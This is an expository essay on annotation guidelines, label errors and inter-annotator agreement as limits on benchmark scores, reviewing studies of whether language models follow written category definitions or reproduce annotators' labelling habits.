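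These errors mattered clinically, because the ophthalmologists' majority grade missed about 16% of the images that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse. Discussion also changed the specialists' own grades. Individual specialists' agreement with the final consensus ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and ophthalmologists' from 0.80 to 0.84, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

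A clearer definition of "mild" would not have helped a doctor who didn't notice the red dots that indicate microaneurysms. In the credit-claiming disputes, by contrast, annotators can all read the same sentence but disagree about which rule applies. Some of the missed microaneurysms may have been lapses of attention, which a second look would fix without any special skill. The specialists' consensus was also not checked independently, and discussion would not have exposed a mistake they all shared.

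Language can require this sort of perception as well. A research team produced the reference labels for *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) with help from an AI system, followed by review and adjudication. Three outside annotators then labelled 102 of the statements without seeing the team's answers. Their majority vote matched the team's label on 78.4% of these statements, a kappa of 0.676. The outsiders agreed with each other about as well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of 0.697, so there is little sign that the team relied on many private conventions.

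The exception was yinyang, a sarcastic style of Chinese speech in which the words may be polite but the meaning is a sneer. Kappa for this style fell to 0.299. Recognising yinyang depends on tone and shared references, which are hard to put into a guideline. The sample must have been small, since it was only part of the 102 statements, and kappa can also be low when one category dominates. The team may also have had its own rule about how much sarcasm was enough. A low kappa can't show whether people missed the sarcasm or noticed it and disagreed about the label.

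### How often papers report guidelines and training

Investigating these questions for a published benchmark requires at least the guideline and an account of how the annotators trained. Usually one or both are missing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in major natural language processing conferences and a journal. The papers contained 2,667 separate annotation tasks.

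| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Readers can therefore usually find out that experts did the labelling, but for about two thirds of tasks they can't read the instructions, and for four fifths they can't tell whether the annotators were trained. Some annotators may have been trained even though the paper doesn't report it. Papers that created datasets reported more than papers that had people rate a model's output, so the figures for benchmarks are probably somewhat better than these averages. The field introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement.

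The percentages are approximate. The researchers searched for papers that mention annotation prominently, which may make reporting look better than it is across the field. They also used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details, and even people found the availability of a guideline one of the harder details to judge.

To check the model's labels, twelve academics labelled a smaller set of papers, having first developed the categories through pilot rounds and long group discussions. The model took part in none of this and worked from a prompt that contained the categories and detailed decision rules. Its alpha against the individual academics' labels was 0.60, while the academics' alpha with one another was 0.59. Despite their discussions, the academics were no more consistent with one another than the model was with them. Either they had managed to write down most of what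 mattered, or the discussions had not produced many shared rules.

### Does expert agreement prove that a guideline is sound?

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence for the labels than for the guideline. Specialists who consistently give the same label are presumably responding to something real, and a benchmark can be useful even if its guideline is incomplete. But the experts may have learned their shared answer from a seminar, a supervisor or years in the same profession. In that case, a model given only the guideline will lose marks for not following rules that the guideline leaves out.

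*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines peer reviews of research papers for bias towards or against particular languages. Its annotators first went through the reviews to help the team find difficult cases and define the labels, then revisited their annotations to make them consistent with the final guideline. The team took the annotators' high agreement as a sign of a high-quality corpus. That may well be true, but the annotators knew the discussions behind each definition, so their agreement doesn't show whether a newcomer with the same guideline would find the same 73 cases of negative bias among 529 review segments.

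Discussion can also produce agreement faster than correct answers, at least among language models. Tseng and colleagues had groups of three models label the expert datasets, read one another's answers and reasons, and then label again. After at most two rounds, agreement was nearly perfect. Accuracy also improved, but the groups still mislabelled some items that at least one member had initially labelled correctly. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer, whether right or wrong, while the others changed theirs more readily. Human panels may behave differently, but their members could similarly defer to a confident senior colleague.

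In Halterman and Keith's test, two experts use only the guideline. This is hard to enforce strictly because experts can't set aside what they already know. Choosing people who have the necessary recognition skills but have never worked with the team helps. For the credit-claiming guideline, these might be native Danish speakers who study EU politics at another university. If they disagreed, poor Danish would be an unlikely explanation, and the researchers would have good reason to look for a rule that their own coders knew but that was missing from the guideline.

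## How label errors and disagreement limit the highest score

When a gold label is wrong, a classifier that gives the right answer is marked wrong. A ceiling is the highest score that a given kind of classifier can be expected to get on a benchmark. One benchmark can have several ceilings, because a model that has learned the annotators' habits can match labels that a model given only the guideline could match only by chance.

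### Random label errors

The simplest case has two categories, "protest" and "not protest", and one intended label for every article, which is the label the intended definition requires. A label error is a gold label that differs from the intended label. Suppose that a share *e* of the gold labels are errors and that a model gives the intended label for a share *a* of the articles. Suppose also that label errors are independent of the model's mistakes, so that a gold label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model gives the intended label.

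The model matches the gold label when both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the articles. It also matches when both are wrong, because with two categories there is only one wrong answer to give. That happens on (1 − a)e of them. So:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% label errors, the formula gives these scores:

| Model's true accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
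|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |

A model that is always right scores 1 − e, or 90%, the highest possible score for any model whose errors are independent of the label errors. Label errors also narrow the gaps between models' scores. The formula equals e + a(1 − 2e), so each point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score, and a five-point gap in accuracy becomes a four-point gap in scores. With more than two categories, the model and the label can both be wrong and still differ, so the "both wrong" column shrinks, but a perfect model still scores 90%.

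Anyone who knows the label error rate e can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), but this estimate is less precise than one from the same number of reliable labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many unreliable test labels are worth one reliable label and found that the number can be surprisingly low. For a model with 95% true accuracy and labels with 10% errors, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives about four, and four cheap labels may well cost less than one from an expert.

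Estimating the error rate requires checking a sample of the labels. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when speakers on Tamil phone calls have finished their turn, one listener checked 197 clips. Where the two labellers on record agreed, which was 62.3% of the test set, the labels were 99.3% accurate. Where they disagreed, accuracy was 93.5%. The weighted average is 97.1%, and the best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not what limited its score. The estimate is rough because it relies on one person's judgements of eight-second clips, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong. But a model that scored well above 97.1% would have to be reproducing some of the label errors.

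### Errors that a model shares with the labels

Independence is a convenient assumption, and a common one. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, lists ten lines of work on modelling label errors, and seven of them assume that labellers err independently of one another. Models and annotators often find the same items hard, though, and a model that trains on the annotators' labels can pick up their mistakes. For two categories, this version of the formula holds whether or not the errors are independent:

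measured error rate = model's error rate + label error rate − 2 × share of items on which both are wrong

The last term is there because an item counts against the model only if the model or the label is wrong, but not both. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an example with spam filters and labels that are wrong 6% of the time. The middle column below adds the independent case.

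| Filter's true error rate | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% |

The filter that makes twice as many mistakes can therefore get the better score, if its mistakes are the same as the labellers'.

In Cormack and Kołcz's own data, changing the labels mostly didn't reverse the ranking of spam filters. They tested 17 filters on 80,476 emails, using one set of labels from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition and two from volunteers on the web. The two volunteer sets disagreed on about 10% of the messages. The choice of labels greatly affected the error rates. One filter had an error rate of 6.8% against a volunteer set and 1.8% against the organisers' labels. But when they ranked the filters by errors, no two sets of labels produced a statistically significant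 reversal. The exception was a measure that uses the filters' confidence scores instead of their verdicts. On that measure, the filter that came first by errors fell to ninth under the organisers' labels.

Volunteers labelling emails probably make many random mistakes, which hurt all filters about equally. A shared misunderstanding is more dangerous. Reidsma and Carletta showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels if the disagreements look like random noise. But if the disagreements follow a pattern, a model can learn it and score better than it should.

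When a model produces or checks the gold labels, those labels can also share errors with the models being tested. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label research questions in astronomy. Two frontier models from different companies gave the same label on 67 of 90 items, a kappa of 0.60, while the two human readings had a kappa of 0.17. If one of those models had supplied the gold labels, the other would have scored 74%, regardless of whether the human readers agreed with the labels.

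### One hundred items, ten of them undecided

A label can be wrong only if the item has a right answer, and under the guideline some items don't. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 articles, the guideline settles the label for 90, and 2% of those gold labels are random slips. The other ten are like the case of the woman standing alone with a placard. The guideline doesn't determine whether they are protests, but the benchmark still has a gold label for each.

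Suppose one model applies the guideline perfectly, giving the intended label on all 90 clear articles, and picks between the two labels with equal probability on the other ten. A second model does just as well on the clear articles and has also learned everything that labelled examples can show about how the annotators treat open cases. Each model's expected number of matches on the clear articles is 90 × 0.98 = 88.2. Their expected matches on the other ten depend on the annotators.

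| How annotators settled the ten open cases | Model with only the guideline | Model that also learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| By a consistent unwritten rule | 88.2 + 5 = 93.2% | 88.2 + 10 = 98.2% |
| At random | 88.2 + 5 = 93.2% | 88.2 + 5 = 93.2% |

So the guideline-only model has a ceiling of 93.2% whether or not there is an unwritten rule to learn. The other model's ceiling is also 93.2% unless there is such a rule, which would raise it by five points. A weaker tendency would raise it by less. If the annotators chose "protest" for eight of the ten, and nothing in the articles explained the two exceptions, a model that had learned this tendency would answer "protest" for all ten, and its expected score would be 96.2%.

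The same calculation works for other proportions:

ceiling = (1 − u)(1 − e) + u × q

Here u is the share of undecided items, e is the rate of random label errors on the rest, and q is the chance that the classifier's answer matches the gold label on an undecided item. If the classifier guesses between two categories on those items, q is 0.5, and its highest possible score falls by almost five percentage points for every ten-point rise in u.

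In the first row of the table, a leaderboard would show a clear winner, although the two models give identical answers wherever the guideline specifies an answer. The winner may still be more useful to the project that made the benchmark if the researchers would endorse the unwritten rule, but the extra five points could be worthless to someone with a different purpose.

Real models rarely guess at random, which makes the problem worse. If all ten open cases depend on the same missing rule, such as whether one person can hold a protest, a model will tend to answer them all the same way. It then scores either 98.2% or 88.2%, depending on whether its answer happens to match the annotators'. The average is still 93.2%, but two equally capable models could score ten points apart because of one missing rule.

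### Is annotator agreement the ceiling?

Few benchmarks come with an estimate of how many items are undecided, so researchers have often treated the annotators' agreement with one another as a shortcut to the ceiling. They reason, plausibly, that if people can't agree on more than 82% of the labels, a computer can't be expected to do better. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this the main hypothesis of a study of 1.6 million tweets. The practice continues in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which compares a classifier of chat messages with a "ceiling" that is simply three annotators' kappa of 0.506.

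A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not a general upper limit on a model's score. If two annotators choose between two categories and are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%, because only that annotator's mistakes cause disagreement.

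The result doesn't depend on the 90%. If each annotator has accuracy p, a perfect model agrees with either of them more often than they agree with each other by this amount:

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

That is positive for any p between 50% and 100%. An imperfect model can also outscore the annotators. In the example, its score passes their 82% once its accuracy exceeds theirs, which is 90%.

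The gap widens when the gold label combines several people's judgements. With three such annotators, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect model scores 97.2% even though any two annotators agree on only 82% of items. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific figures, has a similar gap. Pairs of human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time. The paper rightly warns that these are different quantities and that the comparison doesn't show superhuman skill.

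#### Systems that beat the annotators' agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that a system cannot score higher than its annotators' agreement. They searched the literature and hired a professional search service. They found six papers that stated the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none that cited evidence for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had beaten their annotators' agreement, on tasks from spotting medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in court testimony. Median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and median performance was 0.84.

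Twenty counterexamples refute a universal claim, but they don't show how often it fails, because the search was for systems that had beaten agreement. Some of the margin may also come from comparing different measures. Most of the papers measured the system with F1, while researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. In the example of the two annotators, if the categories are equally common, the annotators' kappa is 0.64. The perfect model's F1 against either of them is 0.90, but its kappa is 0.80, so using kappa for both reduces the model's margin from 0.26 to 0.16.

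Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) avoided the problem by using the same measure for people and models in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated two annotators labelling items that each had a single numerical feature. The higher the number, the more likely each annotator was to choose the positive label. A model was trained on 500 labels from each annotator, and then the model and both annotators labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16.

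The model did better because it was consistent. If each annotator has a 70% chance of calling an item positive, two annotators agree on it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always answers "positive" agrees with each of them 70% of the time. This is the same calculation as for the 90% annotators, but it doesn't require assuming that the item has a right answer.

#### When agreement exceeds the model's score

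Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more or less consistent, added noise to the model's answers, and let the annotators use a second number that the model couldn't see. The model did better than the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

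In all eight combinations where agreement was higher, the model lacked the second number. In seven of them, its answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the model was consistent, but the second number mattered a lot, and the annotators were highly consistent and used identical thresholds. The 46 wins aren't an estimate of how often real models win, because Richie and colleagues chose settings that would produce both outcomes. They suspect the old rule seemed true for so long because earlier models missed much of what annotators noticed. Boguslav and Cohen's figures are consistent with this. Across all the systems they collected, median performance was 0.64 and median agreement was 0.75.

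An unwritten rule works just like the hidden number for a model that has only the guideline. Suppose that each gold label in the 100-article example is one annotator's decision, and that a second annotator from the same team labels the articles with the same 2% rate of slips. The two agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1% of the 90 clear articles, or about 86.5.

| How annotators settle the ten open cases | Two annotators' agreement | Ceiling with only the guideline | Ceiling after learning from labels |
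|---|---|---|---|
| By a consistent unwritten rule | 96.5% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| At random | 91.5% | 93.2% | 93.2% |

Agreement doesn't match any of the four ceilings. In the first row, it is too high for one model and too low for the other. A researcher who used it as the ceiling would conclude that the guideline-only model could gain three more points by reading more carefully, even though it already makes no reading errors.

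Classifiers have scored both below and above the agreement between annotators. For English tweets, Mozetič and colleagues' classifier reached an alpha of 0.52, well below the annotators' 0.61. For Bulgarian it reached 0.378, slightly above their 0.367. They respond that agreement below 0.4 is too low to estimate the limit, which is reasonable advice but also excludes the cases that contradict the hypothesis. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026), adding a classifier to the human annotators as an extra rater raised alpha from 0.68 to 0.73 for one category, so it agreed with the people better than they agreed among themselves. For two other categories, adding it lowered alpha slightly.

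The largest gap is in *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study in which people took tests normally given to models. On a set of short texts labelled by emotion, two annotators agreed with each other on 52.1% and matched the gold labels on 45.8%. The paper reports 87.1% for the best model, but it gives the same figure for that model's average over four English datasets, so the score on this one may be somewhat different. El Assadi and colleagues think the model was reproducing consistent patterns in the labels, not understanding emotion better than people do. That is plausible, and it is what we would expect from the first row of the table. But the sample had fewer than 50 texts, and the annotators worked from instructions that the researchers had reconstructed from the datasets' original papers, so they may have lacked rules that the original labellers had.

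Treating annotators' agreement as the highest possible score can waste money on new labels. According to Richie and colleagues, new labels were collected for SimLex-999, a word-similarity benchmark, partly because systems had reached the annotators' agreement on older benchmarks. If agreement was never the limit, the older benchmarks may still have been able to distinguish good systems from better ones.

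### Calculating a ceiling from disagreement

Annotator disagreement can help estimate the highest possible score, but the agreement rate alone is not enough. Suppose that each gold label comes from one annotator picked at random. A classifier does best by giving each item its most common label, so the highest possible score is the average share of annotators who choose that label. For example, if a large pool of annotators would split 90–10, 70–30 and 50–50 on three articles, the highest possible score is the average of 90%, 70% and 50%, which is 70%. Two annotators picked at random would agree only 63% of the time.

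Benchmarks usually have too few labels per item to measure disagreement on that item accurately. With three annotators, an article that truly splits people 70–30 gets a unanimous label 37% of the time and then appears to cause no disagreement. The observed majority share for such articles averages 79% instead of 70%, so using it to estimate the ceiling gives too high a figure.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates the unavoidable error for GoEmotions, a set of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. A standard classifier's error was 39%, so it could look either well short of its ceiling or already there. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, and methods that try to remove it change the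 estimate again. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. This limit applies only to one pool of annotators working under one guideline, and a clearer guideline could change both how annotators disagree and the resulting ceiling.

When labels are averages of numerical ratings, even a perfect predictor's correlation with them can't exceed the square root of their reliability, the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items rather than the choice of raters. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's judgements of how safe a street looks with the average rating from about seven people per image. The reliability of those averages was about 0.54, so the ceiling was 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, so unreliable ratings explain only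 part of its poor result. Using the reliability itself as the limit would have made the limit too low, as using raw agreement does for categories.

### What agreement does limit

A square root also appears in a theorem about the annotators themselves. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved that agreement sets an upper limit on how accurate the average annotator can be. For K annotators:

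average accuracy ≤ √(mean agreement over all K² pairs)

The K² pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as an agreement of 1. The theorem assumes that annotators are not negatively correlated, meaning that learning one is right about an item must not make it less likely that another is right.

Two annotators agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least the probability that both are right. By assumption, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. An annotator paired with themselves has agreement 1, which is at least their accuracy squared. Averaging over all pairs shows that the mean agreement is at least the square of the average accuracy, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

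For the two annotators who agree 82% of the time, the limit is:

√((1 + 1 + 0.82 + 0.82) / 4) = √0.91 ≈ 95.4%

The annotators' true accuracy is 90%, so the limit holds but is loose. Leaving out the self-pairs gives √0.82, or 90.6%, which is much closer. Xu and colleagues use this lower figure as an approximation that improves with more annotators, but it isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit. For example, if one annotator is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. Leaving out the self-pairs then gives 77.5%, which is below their true average accuracy of 80%, while including them gives a limit of 89.4%.

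So low agreement proves that the annotators can't all be very accurate, though a model could still be right every time. High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators are accurate, because annotators who all make the same mistakes agree perfectly. The theorem's limit is then 100%.

Xu and colleagues also show that a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the gold labels, provided that, where a gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. If this lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator. On SNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' upper limit was 90.4% and a model called SemBERT scored 91.9%. On a five-category test of sentiment in film reviews, the best model scored 59.1%, far below the annotators'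 upper limit of 79.0%.

The theorem's weak point is its condition on the model, which fails if the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes. Suppose a large pool of annotators labels 70% of articles perfectly, but a confusing rule leads six in ten of them to mislabel each of the other 30%. The average annotator is right 82% of the time, and the theorem's limit is about 92.5%. The majority label is wrong on every confusing article, so a model that copies the majority would score 100% against those labels and be judged superhuman, with a true accuracy of 70%.

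Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, in which people had to pick the most common colour or shape, and both held. However, the models in that test learned from computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they had little chance to absorb the annotators' mistakes, unlike models trained on a benchmark's own labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions on each new task, but if the guideline has gaps, someone must first decide what the true labels are.

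## What models take from the written guideline and what they take from the labels

In the 100-article example, both models apply the guideline perfectly. Real models may not, but they can still reach the gold label by relying on what they already associate with the category's name or by copying the labels of similar examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) that these methods usually give the same answer, so an ordinary accuracy score can't show which one a model used.

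### Three routes to the same label

Suppose an article reports that dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike over pay. A model that follows the Crowd Counting Consortium's current definition, which excludes strikes, won't label the picket a protest. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" probably will, since that meaning includes picket lines. A model that has learned from labelled articles will too, if those articles date from when strikes counted. All three would label a march of ten thousand people against a new law a protest, so they would score equally on a benchmark full of such marches.

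*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a word's usual meaning interferes with a new definition. In one prompt, a glossary defined "doctor" as "forest", and the model had to supply a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". Wang measured how strongly each model preferred "forest" to "hospital" under each prompt. Across many such items, all 11 models had a weaker average preference for the defined meaning when the defined word had stronger associations. In the "doctor" example, a small Gemma model still preferred "forest" by a wide margin under both prompts, so an accuracy test would have missed the interference. The effect tended to be smaller in larger models, though none had more than 9 billion parameters.

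Researchers can put a few labelled examples in a model's prompt, or they can fine-tune it on thousands, which adjusts the model itself. Either way, the model can pick up the annotators' unwritten rules and their mistakes.

### Tests that separate the routes

Halterman and Keith designed a set of tests in *Codebook LLMs* to examine what models take from the written guideline and what they take from the labels. Each test changes the prompt in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answers.

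| Test | Change to the prompt | Answers of a model that follows the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered entries | The same categories and definitions appear in a different order | Stay the same |
| Anonymous names | "Riot" becomes "LABEL_1", and so on | Use the new names but sort the texts as before |
| Reassigned definitions | Each definition moves to another category's name | Move with the definitions |
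| Added exclusion | A note rules out a category if the document discusses an elephant | Change only if the note and an elephant are both present |

The tests used BFRS, a 12-category guideline about political violence in Pakistan. All four models in the reordering test changed some answers. Only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B went on to the other tests. Both did worse when the category names were anonymous or reassigned, and both did poorly on the elephant test.

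Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the guideline to see which ones helped Mistral-7B. Most removals lowered its score. But once the clarifications and examples were gone, the model scored higher with the label names alone than with names and definitions. In a separate check of individual answers, the model had labelled one article "rally", a word that appeared in the article's first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of "demonstration".

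Reassigning definitions to different labels is the most direct test, but it is hard to do without introducing confounds. The BFRS entry for riots begins "A riot is a violent clash", so it contradicts the label "assassination" unless someone also edits the text. A model that then answers "riot" may be following one part of the prompt over another, and a human annotator might assume a misprint.

A model can also refuse such a task, which may be the most sensible response. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested this with definitions of how one sentence relates to another. GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions flatly contradicted the category names. A smaller change was to the definition of "entailment", which correctly requires the second sentence to be necessarily true if the first is. GPT-4 scored 0.83 out of 1 with this definition and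 the same with a version that required the second sentence only to be possibly true. Applying the looser definition should have lowered its score, because it would have labelled many neutral pairs as entailment.

### What a guideline in the prompt adds

Models use written rules, especially when category names reveal little about the boundaries between categories. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested this on news reports with two marked actors. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose which of 15 types of action one actor had directed at the other. The types depend on fine distinctions. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". Carrying it out is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

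The models received the category names alone, the names with short definitions, or an enriched guideline with examples and rules for easily confused categories. The table shows their average macro F1 on 1,033 reports. For the columns with two and four categories, He and colleagues merged the 15 types into broader groups.

| Information in the prompt | 2 categories | 4 categories | 15 categories |
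|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.906 | 0.782 | 0.574 |
| Enriched guideline | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.633 |

The models could distinguish the two broadest categories, cooperation and conflict, almost as well from the names alone as with a written guideline. But the names don't show that promised aid counts as "agree" while delivered aid counts as "aid", or that sending peacekeepers to help counts as "aid" and not "mobilize". The enriched guideline contains these rules, and all four models scored highest with it. It added several kinds of guidance at once, though, so the experiment doesn't show which kind helped.

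The same models were also sensitive to the order of the guideline's entries, which should not have mattered. On 312 of the reports, He and colleagues reversed that order in the enriched guideline without changing the wording. An average of 21.2% of answers changed, but accuracy only went from 61.9% to 62.5%. New mistakes must have almost exactly offset corrected ones, and the remaining changes were from one wrong label to another. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling didn't cause the changes. Two research teams could use the same guideline in different orders, report nearly the same accuracy, and publish datasets that label about a fifth of the events differently.

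Replacing the category names with placeholders lowered the score less than we would expect if models relied on names alone. With placeholders, the average F1 was 0.519 when the prompt included the enriched guideline, but 0.152 when it included one labelled example per category and no full definitions. The definitions therefore accounted for much of the score. Reassigning the definitions lowered it to 0.081, but that figure is hard to interpret because He and colleagues left the original names in the instructions and in some of the definitions. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of a contradictory prompt.

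#### Correcting a model's first answer

A guideline might also help by correcting mistakes a model makes without one. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive messages, using a sample of 1,000 from each. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The models first labelled each message given only the category's name. Further prompts added a definition, four labelled examples, or both.

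Only 34.8% of the initial errors disappeared. That average seems to include prompts with deliberately mismatched definitions, but the datasets' own definitions also corrected only about a third of the errors. They changed 11.3% of all answers and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two categories, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of answers must have become right and 4.8% wrong, compared with 19.7% that were wrong at the start.

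The models also rated their own confidence. Among errors made with at least moderate confidence, those rated above 90% were the hardest to correct, and added information fixed only 20.8% of them. In a separate trial, three successive prompts added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. Together, the prompts corrected only 18.7% of errors.

Models tended to classify more accurately when a dataset's definition was close to the concept they already had. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, greater similarity was associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.41 after removing average differences between datasets). A model's ability to reproduce a dataset's texts from memory was not associated with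 higher accuracy. The similarity result is only a correlation, but it is consistent with some models scoring well because the guideline happens to match their prior associations.

Mismatched definitions changed the models' answers. Narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on someone's identity, led models to flag 7 to 12 percentage points fewer messages than the gold labels did. Broad definitions of toxicity led them to flag 9 to 13 points more. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate when a definition was mismatched.

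Average accuracy was 82.6% with one mismatched definition, written for comments on Fox News articles, and 82.0% with the datasets' own definitions. Casanova and colleagues suggest that some gold labels may fit another wording better than the one their dataset states. If so, a model can be marked wrong for following the stated definition, and some of the "errors" that instructions failed to correct may have been right answers.

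### What labelled examples and training add

Mishra and colleagues tested whether training makes a model follow the guideline more closely or only the old labels. They used three sets of political texts: news reports of protests in the United States, reports from the BFRS collection, and sentences from party manifestos. For each set, they reassigned the definitions in ten ways and ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts each time. An answer could match the definition's new name, the original label, or neither.

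| Answers from Mistral-7B | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the reassigned definition | 11% | 13% | 3% |
| Match the original label | 56% | 21% | 30% |
| Another valid category | 32% | 65% | 58% |
| No valid category | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The protest guideline has eight categories, so random guessing would match the reassigned definition 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than Mistral-7B did. The scrambled definitions still disrupted the model's answers. On the Pakistani reports, it matched only 21% of the original labels under the scrambled guideline, but with the category names alone it had a weighted F1 of about 0.45 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is). Mishra and colleagues didn't edit the text of the entries, so leftover names probably explain some of the model's failure to follow the reassigned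 definitions.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test with one rearrangement and 200 texts per dataset. Its answers matched the reassigned definition for 24.5% each of the protest reports and the violence reports, but for none of the manifesto sentences.

#### Fine-tuning

Next, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the human labels and repeated the test. The figures are changes in percentage points.

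| Model and dataset | Matches with the reassigned definition | Matches with the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | −3.9 | +10.8 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | −0.2 | +29.4 |
| Mistral-7B, party manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US protests | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, violence in Pakistan | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, party manifestos | +2.0 | +4.6 |

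Matches with the original labels rose in every case, while matches with the definitions clearly rose only once, by two points, and clearly fell twice. This is unsurprising because every training label fitted the original names, so training never rewarded a model for choosing a definition over a name.

Fine-tuning also raised the models' ordinary scores in all six cases. Halterman and Keith had earlier fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the Pakistani reports with the whole guideline in every training prompt, and its weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82. They present this kind of training as a way to make a model follow instructions better. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that much of such a gain could come from learning how the original annotators used the labels. But Mishra and colleagues trained their own versions of the models, so they didn't test the one that scored 0.82.

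#### Similar examples in the prompt

Examples can have a similar effect without any training. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues found the most similar texts in the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels. They used 8 examples for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence in Pakistan. For comparison, they ran a nearest-neighbour vote, which assigns the most common label among the same examples and uses no language model or guideline. The table shows weighted F1 on held-out data, with Mistral-7B in the first three rows.

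| Method | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline only | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.404 |
| Guideline and similar examples | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Similar examples only | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.555 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.515 |

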